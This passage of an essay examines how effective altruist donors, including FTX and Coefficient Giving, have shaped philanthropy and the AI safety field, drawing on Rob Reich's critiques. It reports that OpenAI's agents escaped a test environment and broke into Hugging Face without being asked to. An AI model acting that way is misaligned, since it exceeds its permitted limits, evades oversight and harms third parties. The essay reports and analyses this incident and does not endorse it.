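The fraud raises the question of whether effective altruism encouraged it. Moskovitz wrote that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient rationalisation, and that "either is bad". After the news broke, MacAskill said that effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. He also admitted that some of FTX's goodwill came from its association with his ideas, and Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) quotes him as saying that he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud". Bankman-Fried soon told a reporter that his ethical persona was mostly a front. His account of his own motives is weak evidence because he was facing prosecution, and one case can't show whether the movement's ideas make fraud more likely.

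There is better evidence that Bankman-Fried's giving helped his business. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, from the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics, the philosophers Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein argue that his public commitment to effective altruism attracted investors and probably distracted attention from a business that sounded to insiders like a Ponzi scheme. Tiku also found that his reputation for self-sacrifice deflected the scrutiny an executive in an unregulated offshore industry might expect. Reich's complaint that people respond to large gifts with gratitude when they should ask questions fits this part of the story well.

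Dependence on one donor would have been a problem even without the fraud. If FTX had been honest and a fall in cryptocurrency prices had ruined it, the Future Fund's grantees would have lost the same money. If nobody had discovered the fraud, a 30-year-old with a foundation staff of about five might have gone on to direct $1 billion a year towards his view of humanity's priorities. He also spent nearly $36 million on the 2022 midterms, $27 million of it through a committee that backed candidates who would prioritise preventing pandemics. His philanthropy promoted the same cause, and voters could not remove him as a philanthropist or as a political donor.

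Some political theorists argue that donors have less power over recipients who have enough donors to choose from. A charity with ten similar funders can refuse one or survive losing it. The Future Fund's grantees often had fewer alternatives, and the people advising them were sometimes close to the donor. The fund's largest grants went to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, advised both.

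FTX also exposes a weakness in Reich's list of complaints. He objects to foundations that last forever, but the Future Fund's grantees suffered because its money disappeared within days. An endowment that Bankman-Fried had already donated from honestly earned money would have protected them. The discovery argument depends on such long-term funding, since a foundation can't support a twenty-year experiment if its funds depend on cryptocurrency prices. Limiting a foundation's life to a few decades would meet Mill's objection and still give grantees some security, but a promise to keep donating from a volatile fortune gives them very little.

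Effective altruism may soon have more rich donors. The AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, and two of them became friends while discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Relying on seven donors is safer for grantees than relying on one, but all seven hold fortunes in the same company.

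## How has effective altruist funding shaped AI safety?

Effective altruist donors probably have more influence over AI safety than over global health, because they started funding it when almost nobody else would. Reich described what happened next in a talk at FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety organisation in Berkeley, which posted the transcript in March 2025. He wondered during the talk whether Open Philanthropy had funded FAR.AI, and said this was "a good bet" wherever he went.

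### From existential to catastrophic risk

In Reich's account, AI safety between 2014 and 2016 was mainly a concern of effective altruists funded by Open Philanthropy. They spoke of existential risk, or "X-risk", often using the example of a machine that wipes out humanity because someone told it to make paperclips. This example did little to persuade national security officials. People in the field then began to talk about catastrophic risk, meaning very large harm short of extinction, such as a mass-casualty biological attack. Someone also built a demonstration of how an AI model could help a person make a biological weapon. Reich guessed that it was people around CivAI, a nonprofit that builds such demonstrations. Officials paid attention because they understood biological weapons, even if they barely understood AI. Reich thinks policy then stayed on that path because it had started there.

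His complaints about poor political judgement and "hubris" concern the early period. He said that he could not name anyone who had planned the change, and that he was describing what he thought had happened, not endorsing it. His word for the change, "rebrand", suggests a plan, but the vocabulary would also have shifted if many people had separately noticed that officials listened to talk of biology and ignored talk of paperclips.

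Reich's dates are also imprecise. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited an academic collection titled *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, so nobody had to invent the phrase for officials. Chatbots that could answer detailed questions about biology appeared only in the 2020s, years after 2015 or 2016, when Reich says the wording changed.

Reich's experience at the US AI Safety Institute is better evidence that the agenda narrowed. When he joined, he told Stanford Impact Labs, in *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024), that he wanted tests to show whether a model would amplify bias and discrimination, as well as to answer questions about weapons and hacking. A year later he told FAR.AI that the institute had concentrated on national security: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves without human help. He thought this focus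 might protect the institute under the new Trump administration. The security framing therefore had a political advantage that didn't depend on donors.

The newer vocabulary now appears in law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers the most powerful models. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, an incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This threshold is far below extinction, but the law also counts incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, which was the original worry.

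Talk of extinction did not disappear either. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how safety groups, after a decade of addressing elites, began paying online video creators to warn the public. One sponsored video promised a trick that "Could Stop AI From Killing You". Reich's account fits what advocates told officials better than it fits the field as a whole.

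### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, is spending far more than it did when Reich gave his talk. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for the grants it has committed:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
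| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It has also simplified its decisions, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A $10 million grant for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.

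Other funders range widely in size. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, though that includes money for work on curing diseases. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, has been another major donor.

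Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thinks parts of the field exist because of this money. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked him about organisations such as Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Berger answered that "specific infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but the grants support his claim. Redwood received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years.

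Redwood's work also shows how much can depend on such a grant. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from the evaluator METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating. This was the nearest thing to a public inquiry into the incident, and a private donor had paid for part of it.

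The next wave of money will come largely from shares in the companies that such groups investigate. If those shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies may shrink. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that the fortunes of Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, also depend heavily on AI. The FTX Future Fund's grantees lost their money because of a fraud, but AI safety groups could also lose theirs in a crash that involves no fraud.

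Another concern is independence from AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Washington Post that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies". Berger denies that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation", although Anthropic's executives favour it as a place to donate.

### Did the priorities follow the money or the evidence?

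The rival explanation that AI safety's priorities followed the evidence works poorly for the early years. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, when the subject offered little money or status, according to Holden Karnofsky, its leader at the time. Berger told Smith that the reasoning was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This kind of expected-value argument can justify a grant before there is much to observe.

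Evidence explains more of what happened after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May to warn about the technology. Both had made their reputations long before effective altruism existed. AI companies also had their own reasons. Reich thinks they readily agreed in 2023 to let the government test new models because they knew what the models might do, and because outside testing let them say they weren't "grading our own homework".

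Berger argues that events have confirmed the early warnings, and that Coefficient's first grants now "look quite prescient". The break-in at Hugging Face supports him. In 2023 Paul Edwards, a Stanford scholar of nuclear war and climate change, dismissed the idea that AI could take over the computers needed to end humanity, because there would be "too many humans in the loop" for 20 or 30 years. The AI agents behind the break-in came nowhere near that, but within three years of his remark they had carried out an attack that their operators had not asked for. People who expected AI systems to slip out of human control in this way deserve credit. Their success is weaker evidence about the odds of extinction, or about whether biological weapons should have been the top policy priority.

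Harms that had evidence but received less donor money offer a better test. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, said in 2023 that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other critics pointed to racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told The Washington Post, in a report that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, that such harms deserve a robust response. He said they have the same root as the larger risks, which is that systems don't behave as their programmers intended. This is only partly true, because a lender's algorithm can discriminate while doing exactly what its programmers wanted, and research on keeping AI under control would not fix that.

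Levine also said that others weren't paying enough attention to the theoretical risks. That is a good reason for one more donor to fund work on them, but it means Open Philanthropy was deliberately not following the existing weight of evidence. Evidence from the 2020s helps explain why governments became willing to listen, and the funding helps explain why people worried about losing control of AI had researchers and organisations ready by then.

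Money can also affect which ideas researchers feel free to challenge. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes that study existential risk, made this complaint when they published "Democratising Risk" in 2021. The paper argues that the field relied on an unrepresentative moral outlook, which mixed the study of extinction with hopes for a vast technological future. They warned that a small group with unusual values should not decide for everyone which risks to accept and which drastic measures to take against them. They wanted to involve more disciplines and make those choices more democratically.

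In a post accompanying the paper, Cremer and Kemp said that colleagues had urged them not to publish it, partly for fear that funders would cut off the authors or their institutes. They published it anyway, and effective altruists debated it at length. They proposed breaking up large funding bodies and giving people lower down more control over grants. Their account shows that some researchers feared the funders, though not that any funder threatened them. Caution can spread without threats when most people in a field apply to the same few donors.

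### Paying for students and policy staff

The Anchorage Daily News reported that by 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work on AI risk. Student organisers on its university fellowship could earn $80,000 a year, and the fellowship also paid $14,500 towards their health insurance and up to $100,000 in group expenses. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. Edwards and the epidemiologist Steve Luby received more than $1.5 million to start an existential risk programme at Stanford, Reich's university.

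Donors brought AI safety, then a neglected topic, into Stanford partly by going around the people who would normally have examined it. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded the university's AI safety student group, planned to recruit widely and "funnel" the most promising members towards careers in the field. He wrote that the group would avoid seeking out "unaligned AI professors". Edwards saw a wider problem in the movement's habit of vetting ideas on its own online forums, which he called an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Yet he came to think there should be room for the subject, and Stanford was soon preparing an ordinary course on it.

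Donors also paid for people to work in Washington. Open Philanthropy's first class of technology policy fellows had 15 members, with ten at think tanks, three in federal agencies and two in Congress. The fellows' interests were broader than Reich's account might suggest. Several worked on biosecurity, and one, who had studied algorithmic fairness, joined a project on equity in public technology.

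The Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs a larger programme of this kind. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start and that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon has placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the White House, and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Senator Jim Banks, whose office had one of the fellows, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

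Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls such placements a conflict of interest because the fellows may work on laws that matter to their funders. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views, and lets the host office decide what a fellow does. Some of its fellows have publicly criticised predictions of an AI apocalypse, so it is hard to treat them as the donors' agents. But a donor who thinks informed staff tend to worry about AI can gain influence without giving instructions.

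Like these fellowships, Reich's own post at the US AI Safety Institute was funded from outside government. Stanford paid for his leave through a public service programme. He joked that one of his main qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything". He also told FAR.AI that he found it "rather strange" that American law lets universities and foundations pay for full-time federal employees. Horizon uses the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 for the same kind of arrangement.

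Reich had a tenured job to return to, while many Horizon fellows are looking for a career in a field where Horizon's donors also pay for many of the jobs. Stanford also has no single cause comparable to reducing AI risk, although it has close ties to the technology industry. But in both cases, someone outside the government decided that a particular kind of expert was worth paying for. Outside funding was tempting because public money was so short. Congress never authorised or funded the AI Safety Institute, and Reich said it ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget.

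### Does the discovery argument support this funding?

Reich defends foundations when they pay for long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid, then let the public judge the results. He did not apply this discovery argument to AI safety at FAR.AI, so any conclusion about how it applies there is an inference from his book.

The early research grants fit the argument well. In 2016 no politician could have won an election by promising research on AI alignment, and companies had little reason to pay for work that might slow them down. Berger similarly thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but will never win majority support. He describes AI safety research as a public good that donors can fund until governments are ready.

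Paying for policy staff fits Reich's argument less well, because the argument depends on elected governments judging an experiment independently. That is harder when the experimenter also trains and pays some of the people who advise on the decision. The same donor might fund the research showing a danger, the group that demonstrates it to officials, and the aide who explains it to a senator. Each grant could be sensible by itself, but together they would weaken the independent check that Reich relies on.

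A donor committing $1 billion a year is running much of a field, not just testing an idea. Berger hopes regulators will eventually hire the experts Coefficient has paid for, much as towns took on Carnegie's libraries, but he says government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Until governments can pay for this work themselves, the public has no practical way to take over the parts it wants or to end the rest.

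### Public institutions and professional norms

Reich wants more AI safety work to happen in public institutions with some protection from party politics and international rivalry. His example is the Federal Reserve, which manages the economy at a distance from elected politicians. When a colleague at the AI Safety Institute thanked the staff for giving up higher pay in industry, Reich objected that they were working in the "distinctively authoritative and legitimate institutions of democratic government", and asked who would prefer a startup.

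This differs from the technocracy Reich accused effective altruists of favouring, though it may sound similar, because the experts get their authority from elected politicians, who create a public body, limit its powers and can abolish it. Nobody elects a foundation. The AI Safety Institute also tested models and advised others without making rules. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates, so Reich's comparison could justify giving experts much more power than the institute had. The institute also had little protection, as the Trump administration showed in 2025 by renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title.

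Reich told FAR.AI that it is "a feature, not a bug of democracy" to lag behind new technology, because early rules may fit it badly. He urged AI safety researchers to have dramatic proposals ready, since he expects large reforms to come after a disaster. One of his examples was the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001. That is an uncomfortable example for a democratic theorist. If donor-funded groups write the proposals that legislators adopt in a panic, the public will have little time to debate them.

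He also wants AI developers to adopt stronger professional norms. In 2022 he called the profession a "late-stage teenager" on ethics and proposed a code of conduct. His model is biomedical research. Soon after helping to develop the gene-editing method CRISPR, Jennifer Doudna joined other scientists in calling for a halt to its use on human embryos that would become babies. When a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, announced in 2018 that he had edited twin girls, conferences and journals excluded him. Reich asks whether any AI developer has faced similar consequences for breaking a norm without breaking the law.

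The comparison slightly overstates how well biology's norms work. The norm did not stop He Jiankui. Reich said He was imprisoned for separate reasons, but a Chinese court jailed him for illegal medical practice over the same experiments. Still, other researchers knew immediately that He had violated the norm, and AI has few norms as clear.

Reich sees professional societies as the best place to draw them, because these societies award the reputation researchers want. He urged his audience to seek election to the boards of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. As evidence of the field's immaturity, he said that under 10 percent of NeurIPS abstracts from 2023 and 2024 contain the word "safety" or "security".

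The claim is plausible, but Reich gave no exact count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, estimated that about 2 percent of all AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 were about safety, which is consistent with his claim but covers a broader set of work. A word search is a crude measure because it misses papers on understanding how models work or making them more reliable if their abstracts use neither word, and it includes papers that mention safety only in passing. Even a perfect count would not show what share of research should be about safety, though it would support his complaint that most researchers are working on making AI more capable, which he called "a terrible allocation of human talent".

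In September 2026, Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, advised California's Department of Technology on carrying out the state's frontier AI law, according to Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich*. Each year the department must review which models and developers the law should cover and recommend changes to the legislature. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments from anyone interested until June 2026, but elected legislators decide whether to change the law.
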